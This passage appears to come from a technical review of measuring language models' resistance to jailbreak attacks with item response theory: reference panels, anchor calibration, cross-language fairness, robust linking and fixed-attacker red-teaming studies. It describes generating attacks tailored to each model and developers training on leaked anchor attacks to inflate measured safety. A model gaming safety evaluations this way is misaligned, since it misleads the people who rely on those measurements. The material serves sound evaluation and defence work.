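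The new items match the new model's resistance, but as with any regenerated attacks, this doesn't place the items or the model on the scale. Testers therefore give the new items to the panel and keep the panel's resistances fixed at their earlier values, so each item's strength is the only unknown.

For example, suppose a panel model with a resistance of 0.50 passes a new item 25% of the time. The logit of 25% is −1.10, so the item's strength is 0.50 + 1.10 = 1.60. If the new model passes the same item half the time, its resistance is also 1.60. In practice, the fit uses results from all nine panel models. Testers then re-estimate the new model's resistance from its responses to both the anchors and the new items, keeping the old anchors' strengths fixed.

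Psychometricians call this fixed parameter calibration. The alternative is to refit the whole scale whenever new items arrive, which can change the scores of models tested years earlier. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues compared the two methods in *Growing Pains*, adding ordinary benchmarks one dataset at a time. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, both methods recovered the order of the models equally well, with rank correlations of 0.94 on one group of benchmarks and 0.98 on another. Each addition took a constant amount of work when the old anchors were fixed, while refitting took more work as the anchors accumulated.

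They also found that anchors need to cover the whole range of items. Prediction errors were much larger when they chose the questions that best separated strong from weak models instead of a representative spread. If testers freeze the anchors, any error in an anchor's strength stays in the scale and affects every model they place later.

### Removing one panel model at a time

To check whether the scale depends on any one panel model, Wang and colleagues removed each of the nine in turn and refitted the strengths using the other eight. They then placed the removed model on the new scale. In the refusal category, no model moved by more than 0.034 logits.

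Removing Qwen3-30B-A3B makes this result more impressive because that model stands 1.15 logits above the next one in the table. Placing it using the other eight meant going well above their range. But the anchors still included items that had qualified because Qwen3-30B-A3B passed them 20–80% of the time. A tester placing a new model would not have used that model's results to choose the anchors.

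Individual items moved more than the models did. The median shift in strength was 0.115 logits, and 5% of the shifts exceeded 0.438. When Wang and colleagues simulated responses that followed the Rasch model exactly, these figures averaged only 0.035 and 0.120. Sampling error therefore explains only part of the movement, and some must come from differences between panel models in the relative strength of particular items. In each category, at least one item moved by more than 10 logits. Errors in item strength had little effect on the models' positions because each position averages over hundreds of items.

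The test also compares nearly identical panels, since any two of the eight-model panels share seven models. A panel of nine other models might give quite different strengths, and Wang and colleagues leave that test to future work.

Nine models is a small panel compared with related work. Li and colleagues calibrated each of their benchmarks on between 3,467 and 4,680 models. Habba and colleagues found that 25 reference models were enough for one group of benchmarks, but predictions for another group were unstable with 25 and became reliable only at about 100. Those numbers don't carry over directly, because Habba and colleagues estimated several quantities per question and the Rasch model needs only one per item. Wang and colleagues also have up to 40 responses per cell, but extra responses from the same nine models can't show how a different kind of model would react to an item.

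### Whether generated items land at the 50% point

Wang and colleagues also ran the search on each panel model and then gave all the generated items to the whole panel. If the method works, items that a model passes half the time during the search should have a strength on the common scale close to that model's resistance, so its predicted pass rate on them should be about 50%.

In the refusal category, seven of the nine models had predicted pass rates reasonably close to 50%, between 47% and 63%. The exceptions were Mistral-Nemo-12B at 71% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at 83%. A pass rate of 83% has a logit of 1.6, so the items generated for the DeepSeek model are roughly 1.6 logits weaker on the common scale than they should be for a model with its resistance. More resistant models still generally received stronger items, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

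Wang and colleagues attribute the two misses to the limits of the Rasch model. A more specific explanation is that the search found weaknesses peculiar to those models. If the DeepSeek model fails an item half the time but most of the panel resists it, the item will get a low strength because eight of the nine votes come from other models. This is another form of the own-model advantage, so testers who relied only on a new model's generated items would underestimate its resistance. The final estimate also uses the old anchors, which limits this error.

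The fit behind these figures included the own-model cells, which are close to 50% by design, so Wang and colleagues repeated the fit without those cells. The average predicted pass rate across the nine models was 60%, up from 59%, but the rank correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.82. Without the most and least resistant models, the correlation was 0.68.

The refit is the better guide to how the method will perform in use, because testers placing a new model estimate the strengths of its generated items from the panel's responses alone. Even so, a correlation of 0.82 across nine models shows that the search adapts to its target and doesn't just produce items of average strength.

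### Five models from outside the panel

The last test used five models from families outside the panel: Olmo-3-7B, Granite-4.1-8B, Phi-4, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Falcon-H1R-7B. Wang and colleagues gave each one all the anchors and compared the resulting resistance with the estimate from the short adaptive test.

For refusal, the two estimates differed by 0.02 logits for models inside the panel's range. Three of the five models were outside it, and for those the gap was 0.83 logits before the search added any new items. The short test is therefore accurate where the panel covers the range well, and the larger gap elsewhere justifies having a trigger for generating new items.

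But both estimates use the same frozen strengths. If those strengths are wrong for a new kind of model, the short test and the full test will both be wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the error. An independent check would need a measurement from outside the scale, such as the success rate of a separate attack search on the same five models.

### Falcon-H1R, far above the panel

Wang and colleagues place Falcon-H1R-7B at a resistance of +3.28, which is 2.23 logits above the most resistant of the nine panel models. By this estimate, the odds that any given attack succeeds are about nine times lower on Falcon than on that model.

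Items that Falcon passes half the time would have a strength of 3.28. The least resistant panel model, at −0.76, should pass such an item 1.7% of the time, and the most resistant, at +1.05, should pass it 9.7% of the time. In 40 trials, the least resistant model would pass about once and the most resistant about 4 times. The least resistant model would have no passes about half the time.

These items would usually fail the anchor rule, which requires at least one panel model to pass an item between 20% and 80% of the time. A model at +1.05 passes an item of strength 2.44 20% of the time, so the panel can't reliably calibrate items much stronger than that. When Wang and colleagues ran the search on the panel models, even the strongest set of refusal items averaged only +0.67.

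With so few passes, small judging errors can shift the estimate substantially. Suppose a panel model's true pass rate on a very strong item is 3%, but the judge mistakes 2% of its harmful responses for safe ones. The observed pass rate would be 4.9%, making the item look 0.52 logits weaker than it is. At a true pass rate of 50%, the same judging error would shift the estimate by only 0.04 logits. Because the error pushes every new item in the same direction, generating more items won't remove it.

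Off-topic answers could have a similar effect if a model occasionally gives them no matter how strong the attack is. Refusal was the only category in which a statistical model that allows for a minimum pass rate predicted unseen cells better than the Rasch model.

Falcon's results on the old anchors raise the same difficulty from the other side. A model at +3.28 should pass an anchor of strength 0 about 96% of the time, so its position depends heavily on a small number of failures. The response limit cut off 13.8% of Falcon's responses in this category, and the judge rated those responses safe 28 percentage points less often than complete ones. Wang and colleagues calculate that such cut-offs could shift the pass rate by at most the product of these two figures, 3.9 points, which is just below their 4-point threshold for flagging a result. A 4-point change equals 0.16 logits near 50%, but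 0.74 logits between 92% and 96%.

The nearest panel model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sometimes fell into loops of garbled characters on refusal items, and 22.9% of its responses hit the length limit. Wang and colleagues flagged only this combination of model and category out of the panel's 36, and said its pass rate could shift by up to 10 points. This model matters most for very strong items, because it should pass them more often than any other panel model.

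Falcon is still probably more resistant than the panel on these tests, because it resists almost everything the other models fail, and a shift of half a logit would not change that. How far above them it belongs is uncertain. In the sycophancy category, where models have to stick to a correct answer under pressure, Falcon's estimate reached the program's limit of 10 logits. The responses in that category were enough to place Falcon beyond the available items, but not to establish how far beyond.

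Adding reference models with resistances between +1 and +3 would help settle Falcon's position more than running more trials on the current nine. Those models would pass the strongest items often enough for testers to measure how strong the items are. Testers could also remove the three or four most resistant models at once, choose new anchors from the rest, and check whether they can still place the removed models correctly. That would test a longer extrapolation than removing one model at a time.

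### Why a standard error of 0.03 is too small

For the five new models, the reported standard errors in the refusal category average 0.03 logits, which suggests a 95% interval of about ±0.06. These standard errors include only the randomness in each new model's responses, and leave out any errors in the item strengths, the Rasch model or the judging.

Uncertainty in the item strengths alone noticeably increases the standard error for a model like Falcon. Suppose testers generate 50 items with a strength of 3.28 and Falcon passes each one half the time in 40 trials. If the strengths were known exactly, the standard error of Falcon's resistance would be 1/√(50 × 40 × 0.25) = 0.045 logits. But the panel passes each item roughly 15 times in 360 trials, so each strength has a standard error of about 0.27, compared with 0.11 for an item in the middle of the panel's range. Averaged over 50 items,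 this uncertainty contributes a standard error of 0.27/√50 = 0.038. The combined standard error is about 0.06, even if the Rasch model is exactly right and the panel's resistances contain no error.

The Rasch model isn't exactly right. When Wang and colleagues hid a tenth of the refusal cells and predicted them from the others, the typical error was 25 percentage points, or about one logit for rates near 50%. Sampling error in 40 trials accounts for at most 8 of those points. Most of the rest comes from how particular models respond to particular items, along with some uncertainty in the fitted strengths.

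More trials per item don't reduce this kind of error, because a model with an unusual weakness to an item will show it in all 40 trials. If a typical item is off by one logit for a new model, and the errors are independent, averaging over 293 equally informative anchors leaves a standard error of 1/√293, or about 0.06. That is twice the reported figure for a model in the middle of the scale. The error would be larger for Falcon, which passes most anchors so easily that they provide little information, and for any model if similar items share their errors, as variations on one kind of attack probably do.

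Even the unit of the scale is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues refit the same refusal data with a different standard method, the items kept almost the same order, but their strengths were spread about 14% more widely. If Falcon's position stretched by the same proportion, it would move from +3.28 to about +3.7. This matters when comparing distances in logits between studies that used different methods, but it wouldn't affect the ranking of models on a single scale.

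*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) shows how analysts can carry some of this uncertainty into the final result. Its method draws many plausible sets of item values from the fitted model, repeats the linking for each set, and includes the spread of the linked results in the error. Before linking, it drops anchors whose estimates haven't settled. For an attack scale, analysts could re-estimate a new model's resistance under many plausible sets of attack strengths. They could also resample whole items and panel models, which would capture some of the misfit that repeated trials can't remove. Neither step would correct a judging error that affects every set in the same way.

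### The cost of a panel and of a full matrix

A fixed panel eventually requires fewer responses per new model than a full transfer matrix as the number of models grows. With 50 generated items per model and 40 trials per item, running a new model's items on the nine-model panel takes 9 × 50 × 40 = 18,000 responses, however many models testers have already placed. To add the new model to a full matrix of n models, testers have to run the existing models' attacks on it and its attacks on all n existing models. This takes 2n × 50 × 40 responses, which is 20,000 for the sixth model and 200,000 for the fifty-first.

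The table compares the total responses needed for models outside the panel. It includes the 180,000 responses needed to set up the panel's scale and about 2,000 for each model's adaptive test. It excludes the searches, which both designs need whenever testers generate attacks for a model, and the reruns of attacks on their own source models.

| Models tested | Full matrix | Panel, new items for every model | Panel, existing anchors only |
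|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180,000 | 380,000 | 200,000 |
| 50 | 4,900,000 | 1,180,000 | 280,000 |
| 100 | 19,800,000 | 2,180,000 | 380,000 |

If every model needs new items, the full matrix takes less work for up to 16 models, and the panel takes less from 17 onwards. Models inside the panel's range need no new items, so the actual work for the panel design falls between the values in the last two columns.

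All nine panel models also have downloadable weights, so testers can keep them unchanged for as long as they have the hardware. By contrast, when a company withdraws an old commercial model, nobody can fill its column for new attacks. Testers will still need to add stronger models to the panel over time, or more and more new models will end up where Falcon is.

The savings come from leaving most cells of the matrix empty. Testers try each new model's items on that model and on the nine panel members, but not on the other new models. They can then compare the models' overall resistance, but can't see whether attacks found on one new model work unusually well on another. Testing a pair of new models on each other's items would take 4,000 more responses, so testers could fill in only the cells where they suspect a shared weakness.

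## Whether every model finds the same attacks hard: evidence from safety benchmarks

A reference panel and a full transfer matrix both depend on attacks having the same order of strength on every model. If attack P works better than attack Q on one model but worse on another, neither is stronger in general, and a model's estimated resistance depends on which attacks testers used. The order differed somewhat between models in Wang and colleagues' nine-model panel, but nine models are too few to establish how common this is. The larger studies come from safety benchmarks, which give every model the same prompts.

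### Discrimination and the two-parameter model

Attacks can change order even if models differ in only one respect. An attack's discrimination is how sharply its success rate falls as the target's resistance rises. The Rasch model gives all attacks the same discrimination, while the two-parameter model gives each attack its own:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (strength − resistance)))

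An attack's strength is still the resistance at which it works half the time. The table shows two attacks with a strength of 0, with the logit of each success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Discrimination | Success on a model with resistance −2 | Success on a model with resistance +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 98% (+4) | 2% (−4) |
| Q | 0.5 | 73% (+1) | 27% (−1) |

P works better than Q on the weak model but worse on the resistant one. The best additive fit to these four logits would be off by 1.5 logits in every cell. In a transfer matrix, those errors would look like pair-specific transfer, although nothing here is specific to a pair. Low discrimination can also be an artifact of judging. If a judge flags responses to some attack more or less at random, that attack's success rate will hardly depend on the model.

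In the largest study of this question, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 chat models to the prompts of eight safety benchmarks, with one response per prompt at temperature zero. They dropped prompts that every model handled alike and fitted the two-parameter item response model to the remaining 5,067, separately for each benchmark. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

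It is less clear whether estimating a separate discrimination for each prompt is worthwhile. Two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, score a statistical model on how well it fits, with a penalty for each parameter. The two-parameter model scored better on all eight benchmarks by AIC, but the Rasch model scored better on seven of them by BIC. The two-parameter model has an extra parameter for every prompt, and with 170 AI models the penalty per parameter is about 5 under BIC, compared with 2 under AIC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to this penalty and don't take it as evidence that discriminations are equal.

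They are probably right, but their own check shows that 170 models give poor estimates of the individual values. They split the models in half, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards the middle raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Li and colleagues could estimate a discrimination and a guessing rate for every question because they had thousands of models. With a panel of nine models, separate discrimination estimates would be unreliable even with 40 trials per cell.

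Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that estimation methods designed for human testing may not work for AI benchmarks, which typically have fewer test-takers than human exams, more items, and abilities that bunch together.

### The case for the Rasch model

An advantage of the Rasch model over the two-parameter model is that the comparison between two attacks doesn't depend on which AI model testers use. Suppose attacks P and Q have strengths 1 and 0, and testers try both on an AI model with resistance r. The odds of success are e^(1−r) for P and e^(−r) for Q, so P's odds are e times Q's, or about 2.7 times, whether the AI model is weak or robust.

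In the two-parameter model, the difference between the two logits is

(discrimination of P × strength of P) − (discrimination of Q × strength of Q) + (discrimination of Q − discrimination of P) × r

The resistance r drops out only if the discriminations are equal. Otherwise, the gap between two attacks depends on the panel. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, describe a related advantage of the Rasch model, under which a test-taker's total score contains all the information in the responses about their ability. Under the two-parameter model it doesn't, because which items they got right also matters.

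But attacks have these properties of the Rasch model only if they discriminate equally between models. If they don't, a Rasch fit still gives each attack a single strength, but one that changes with the panel. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, warn that difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular population of models responds and aren't intrinsic to the items. Testers with a large matrix could check for equal discrimination by measuring the gap in strength between two sets of attacks on the weaker half of the models and again on the more resistant half. Under the Rasch model, the two gaps should agree.

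The choice between the two statistical models seems to matter little for ranking AI models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) fitted both to 1.9 million responses. The two-parameter model fitted better by both AIC and BIC, with discriminations from 0.27 to 8.11, yet the two sets of resistances correlated at 0.977. Unequal discrimination is a bigger problem when comparing the strength of attacks or placing an AI model that lies far from the others on the scale.

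### One dimension within a benchmark, several across benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model with a single safety dimension to each of six benchmarks, using between 29 and 82 AI models. On every benchmark, ranking the AI models by fitted ability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by plain safety score, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The fitted abilities also separated models with nearly identical scores. On a set of 1,000 prompts people had written to provoke harmful responses, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

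Much of that spread comes from the logit scale. A score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses out of 1,000, and a score of 0.999 means one. Their logits differ by 3.8 before anyone estimates a discrimination. So the method separates models near the maximum score, but the distances there depend on very few failures, as Falcon's did in the reference-panel study.

Even if each benchmark measures a single dimension, the benchmarks together can measure several, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. For the 134 models with complete scores, they estimated each model's ability on each of the eight benchmarks, then used factor analysis to see how few dimensions could reproduce the correlations between these abilities. One dimension explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

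| Dimension | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless requests that look suspicious. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Some apparent resistance to attack is therefore a general readiness to refuse requests, including harmless ones. Averaging all eight scores would hide this, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the dimensions separately.

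They treat only two dimensions as robust, because some of their criteria favoured two and others three. The scoring methods, listed in the last column of the table, are another reason for caution. No two groups share a method, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks scored by phrase matching. Nguyen and colleagues found that phrase matching can disagree greatly with other judges on translation-based attacks, so these two benchmarks could correlate partly because they both use it. Rescoring all the responses with one judge would show how much of the structure remains.

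Not all of these dimensions matter for attacks, since truthfulness is different from resisting misuse. But even the benchmarks of harmful requests didn't all fall into one group. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, but AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer also test refusal of harmful requests, and neither was in their group. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlated at only 0.65. If attacks differ in the same way, two rows of a transfer matrix could rank the same targets differently because one row contains more attacks of a certain kind. Analysts could then fit a separate scale for each kind of attack, or give every model two resistances.

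Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence for a single scale. In their main set of prompts, the first dimension was 7.37 times as large as the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required for using one scale. In a second dataset the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. Their 61 test-takers were only 16 different models, most of them run at several sampling settings, so there were fewer chances for differences between models to appear than the number 61 suggests.

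### Choosing anchors across ten languages

The study by Zhang and colleagues is also a detailed example of how to choose anchors when nobody knows which items are fair. They gave the 61 model configurations 315 jailbreak prompts in each of ten languages, ten times each. They wanted to separate languages in which models are less safe overall from prompts that are unusually effective in one language. Their formula for the logit of a safe response is

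discrimination × [(model's resistance + model's adjustment for the language) − (prompt's difficulty + language's difficulty + prompt's extra difficulty in that language)]

The last term is differential item functioning, with languages as the groups. Analysts need anchors, which here are prompts whose extra difficulty they hold at or near zero, to separate this term from the language's overall difficulty. Without anchors, a shift in the term can cancel a shift in the overall difficulty.

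To find anchors, Zhang and colleagues first dropped prompts that models handled safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because these contain little information. For each remaining prompt, they calculated Lord's chi-square, which measures how much the prompt's difficulty and discrimination differ between English and another language, relative to the uncertainty of the estimates. They averaged it over the nine other languages and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. Since they didn't expect even these to be perfectly fair, they let each anchor's extra difficulty deviate slightly from zero.

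The usual method starts with a provisional set of anchor prompts, removes those that look unfair, and repeats. When tried on the ten languages, it left no anchors, because almost every prompt looked unfair in at least one language. A transfer matrix with many model families could have the same problem.

The screening has the same circularity that Zeileis faced with the mathematics exam. Comparing a prompt's difficulty in English and Swahili requires a common scale, but the anchors are needed to create that scale. Wallin and Huang point out that repeating the procedure until the anchors stop changing doesn't prove that they are fair, since each round uses the scale from the round before.

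Zhang and colleagues therefore checked their anchors with two older methods that need no fitted scale and instead compare responses to a prompt between test-takers with the same total score. Both methods ranked the prompts somewhat like the original screening did, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.24. By the more reliable method, a typical anchor still behaved unevenly in 3.0 of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for other prompts. The check isn't fully independent, because the total score includes unfair prompts and, in Wallin and Huang's account, itself serves as an anchor.

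The list of unfair prompts also depends on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with each of the other languages in turn, the sets of 100 prompts with the largest extra difficulty shared roughly 55 prompts, an average overlap of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the models was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the unfair prompts with the most extreme values. A large residual for an attack may also reflect an error, so someone should read the responses before concluding that two models share a weakness.

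### What contaminated anchors do

Simulation avoids the circularity because the researchers decide which prompts are fair. Zhang and colleagues used the Rasch model to simulate data of the same size as their own. They made between 10% and 50% of the prompts unfair, typically by 0.46 logits, and ran their screening 300 times in each condition. The table shows what share of the 40 chosen anchors was unfair.

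| Unfair prompts in the pool | Anchors picked at random | Screened, shifts in both directions equally | Screened, all shifts making prompts harder | Screened, shifts resembling the real estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | about 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

Screening works well even when half the prompts are unfair, as long as the shifts go in both directions. If they all go in one direction, screening becomes unreliable, and it does worse than picking at random when half the prompts are unfair. When half the prompts are shifted by the same amount, it is impossible to tell from the responses which half is unfair.

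These figures imply that if 50% of the prompts are unfair and the shifts go in one direction, a link based on a simple average over the anchors would be off by 0.604 × 0.46, or about 0.28 logits. With 25% unfair prompts, it would be off by only 0.04 logits. If the shifts go in both directions, they largely cancel.

Leaked attacks are likely to resemble the one-directional case, because when a developer trains a model on some of the anchor attacks, those attacks all become less effective on that model. Zhang and colleagues drew the shifts in the last column from their own estimates, which already depend on the anchors they chose. They therefore treat that column as a consistency check and not as independent validation, although its results look more reassuring.

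### Questions that favour a model family

Languages are groups of test conditions, but the more important groups for a transfer matrix are model families, and the best evidence on these comes from tests of ability. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) searched five widely used benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning for questions that favour one of five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi).

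They split the models' publishers into two equal groups. For the models in one group, they estimated each model's profile of abilities without using family labels, then measured how much easier or harder each question was for a family than those profiles predicted. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest family effects, weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty, and used them to rank the models in the other group. Then they swapped the groups and repeated the process.

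The overall rankings barely changed, with correlations between 0.900 and 0.948, but comparisons between models with close scores were less stable. The next table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Pairs that changed order on the fairer questions | Pairs that changed order on random subsets of the same size |
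|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the original order of two near-tied models predicted their new order barely better than chance. Family differences explain only part of this, because near-tied models of the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than on random subsets, on the same four benchmarks.

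Questions with large family effects in one half of the publishers tended to have them in the other half too. This was true even on WinoGrande, where removing those questions reordered near-tied models no more often than removing random questions did. But no family gained consistently across benchmarks, and a search for types of content that might explain the effects found no reliable explanation. Shared training data, similar internal representations or the habits of the people who adapt a family's models could all produce such a pattern.

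For attacks, this suggests that family effects will seldom reverse the ranking of two models that differ greatly in resistance, but could easily determine the ranking of two that are close. The benchmarks each had between 1,267 and 14,042 questions, so such effects could average out. The competition's matrix had only 44 attacks in its Opus 4.5 row, so a few that happen to work better on one family would have more influence there.

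### Why regenerated attacks may behave differently

Fonseca Rivera, Spagliardi and Zhang and their colleagues all tested their models on fixed sets of safety prompts, and Zheng and Yang used fixed questions unrelated to safety. Some of the safety prompts began as attacks written by people, but none of these studies searched for new attacks on the models they tested. They therefore don't show whether attacks generated separately for each model keep the same order of difficulty from model to model.

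The ranking of attacks by difficulty probably varies more across models for regenerated attacks than for fixed prompts, partly because each regenerated attack has an advantage on the model it was made for. Another reason is that many of the fixed prompts are plain requests, which mostly test whether a model refuses. A disguised attack works only if the model can also follow the disguise, so the model's ability may be a further dimension.

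The competition's matrix is large enough for a first test of whether each row needs more than a single strength. Its thirteen source models give 13 × 12 = 156 cells, excluding the diagonal. The additive model uses 25 free parameters, and giving each row its own discrimination would add 12. If the extra parameters greatly improved predictions for cells left out of the fit, a single strength per row would be too simple. The four-model matrix is too small for this test because it had only five degrees of freedom to spare, and the three extra parameters would leave two.

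Even then, a row could appear to have low discrimination when every attack in it followed the Rasch model perfectly. A row averages over many attacks, and if their strengths vary widely, its success rate falls slowly as resistance rises. Fitting the individual attacks, with their strengths allowed to vary within a row, would distinguish this effect from low discrimination in the attacks themselves.

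### How many shared models a link needs

A Rasch link uses a single number, which works only if a gap of one logit on the old test is still one logit on the new test. Testers can check this only if enough models take both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, calculated how many that requires. The paper examines the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, including what happens when a new version of a test replaces an old one. It fits a straight line:

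new score = constant + slope × old score

If the slope is 1, every model's score on the new test differs from its score on the old one by the same amount. A slope of 1.2 makes the gaps between models 20% wider on the new test, so adding one number to every score can't convert between the two.

Costa's main example is a test by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI agents can complete. Seven systems had taken both versions of the test, and on a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Six systems had taken both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and there the slope was 0.976 in logits, with an interval from 0.793 to 1.159. That interval is too wide to establish a plain shift, although the slope is close to the 1 that a plain shift would give. Using raw percentages instead of logits would have changed the slope to 1.312, so the choice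 of scale matters as much as the number of systems.

With links of this size, testers have an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if it differs by about 25% or more. Costa estimates that to detect a 10% difference, they would need 31 shared models in the first case and 23 in the second. By the same calculation, they could detect a difference of about 20% with nine shared models and about 15% with thirteen. An undetected error in the slope matters most for models far from the centre of the scale. For a model as far out as Falcon, which is 3.28 logits above the panel's average, a 20% error in the slope would produce an error of about 0.66 logits.

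As Costa says, the figures of 23 and 31 are illustrations, because they assume the same noise and spread of scores as the two examples, neither of which involved attacks. Testers would need only about a quarter as many shared models if the models' resistances were twice as widely spread. A panel with a few very weak and a few very resistant models can therefore make a better link than a larger panel of similar ones.

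Averaging over more shared attacks also reduces random error. If each attack is off by about one logit at random, as in the nine-model panel, the average has a standard error of 0.32 logits with 10 shared attacks, 0.16 with 40 and 0.10 with 100. Adding more shared attacks doesn't help if a developer has trained on them.

### Robust linking

Analysts can limit the damage from bad anchors without knowing which ones are bad. Wallin and Huang give a five-item example that can be adapted to attacks. Suppose models X and Y are equally resistant, but Y's developer trained it on two of the five anchor attacks. On the three anchors Y wasn't trained on, the gap between the models is 0 logits. On the other two, Y appears more resistant by 0.6 and 0.8 logits.

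The average gap is 0.28 logits, so an ordinary link would place Y 0.28 too high. The median gap is 0, which is correct. An analyst who used only the last attack as an anchor would place Y 0.8 too high, and the three untouched attacks would appear to work unusually well on Y.

Taking the median is the simplest form of robust linking, which limits the influence of anchors far from the others. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2022) treats unfair items as outliers in this way, so analysts don't have to choose anchors beforehand. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* describes a version of robust linking that Duolingo applied to its English test for human learners. Ordinary least squares penalises the square of each anchor's discrepancy, so the worst anchors have the most influence. Duolingo's method penalises small discrepancies by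 their square but large ones roughly in proportion to their size, so an anchor's influence levels off. Before that step, it removes the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, repeating this up to five times.

A robust link can also show whether bad anchors change the estimated difference between groups. *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) compares two estimates of that difference, one that weights all items equally and one that gives unfair items less weight. In the five-attack example, the two estimates are 0.28 and 0, so the bad anchors do change the result. If the estimates agreed, some anchors could still be unfair, but their effects would roughly cancel.

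All these methods assume that the fair anchors outnumber the unfair ones, or at least that the unfair ones aren't mostly biased in the same direction. If Y's developer had trained on three of the five attacks, with gaps of 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6, and the method would treat the two attacks left out of training as the outliers. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows the same failure, and no calculation on the anchors alone can fix it.

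Testers can guard against it by keeping some anchors secret and linking twice, once with the public anchors and once with the secret ones. If Y looks clearly more resistant with the public anchors than with the secret ones, its developer may have trained on the public set.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested another check, person-fit, which flags a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either only in their weakest category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. The check flagged 90% and 97% of these runs, respectively, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. Training on a few leaked anchors might produce a similar pattern, because the model would resist some strong attacks but still fail against weaker ones. But when the instruction to be cautious applied to every prompt, the check flagged only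 35% of runs. A model trained on all the anchors could likewise be mistaken for one that is more resistant in general.

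## Keeping the attacker the same instead of the attack

Replays, anchors and reference panels all depend on trying the same attack text on several models. Testers can instead keep the attacker the same, giving one person, language model or search program an equal budget to write new attacks against each model. The attacker's strength then replaces the attack's strength in the Rasch formula. Since every model faces the same attacker, success rates under the formula differ only because the models' resistances do.

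The four-model study already included a small test of this kind, since it used the same search program to attack every model. Based on the program's success rates after ten attempts per goal, the two gpt-oss models were 1.56 logits apart, close to the 1.69 estimated from the replayed attacks. The agreement is partly luck, because allowing ten attempts widens gaps on the logit scale and the replay estimate has a large error.

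A fixed-attacker test produces a table laid out like a transfer matrix, except that each row is the model that writes the attacks rather than the model on which testers found them. The attacks in every cell are tailored to that cell's target, so every cell has the own-model advantage that a transfer matrix has only on its diagonal.

### Twenty-two attackers and twenty-nine targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open-weight models, and the 29 targets also included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers removed the attackers' own safety training, because a capable model that refused to attack would look weak. The attackers used up to four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with about 25 attempts per request. A request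 counted as a success if any attempt worked, according to a judge that took no part in the search. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.88 in their introduction and above 0.84 in their results. The correlation fell to 0.67 when they used only one method on a smaller set of pairs, and to 0.62 when they repeated that test with different harmful requests. Scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and mathematics. The researchers speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion, though a correlation with multiple-choice scores supports that only weakly.

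On any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line in logits:

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score)

The slope k is how quickly success rises with the attacker's capability, and b is the logit of the success rate when the two models have equal scores. If k were the same for every target, this would be the additive model used for transfer matrices, with k × logit(attacker's score) as the attacker's strength and k × logit(target's score) − b as the target's resistance.

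Panfilov and colleagues give a median line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. On that line, an attacker that scores 60% succeeds on 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%. The attacker succeeds on 31% when the two scores are equal and 10% when they are reversed.

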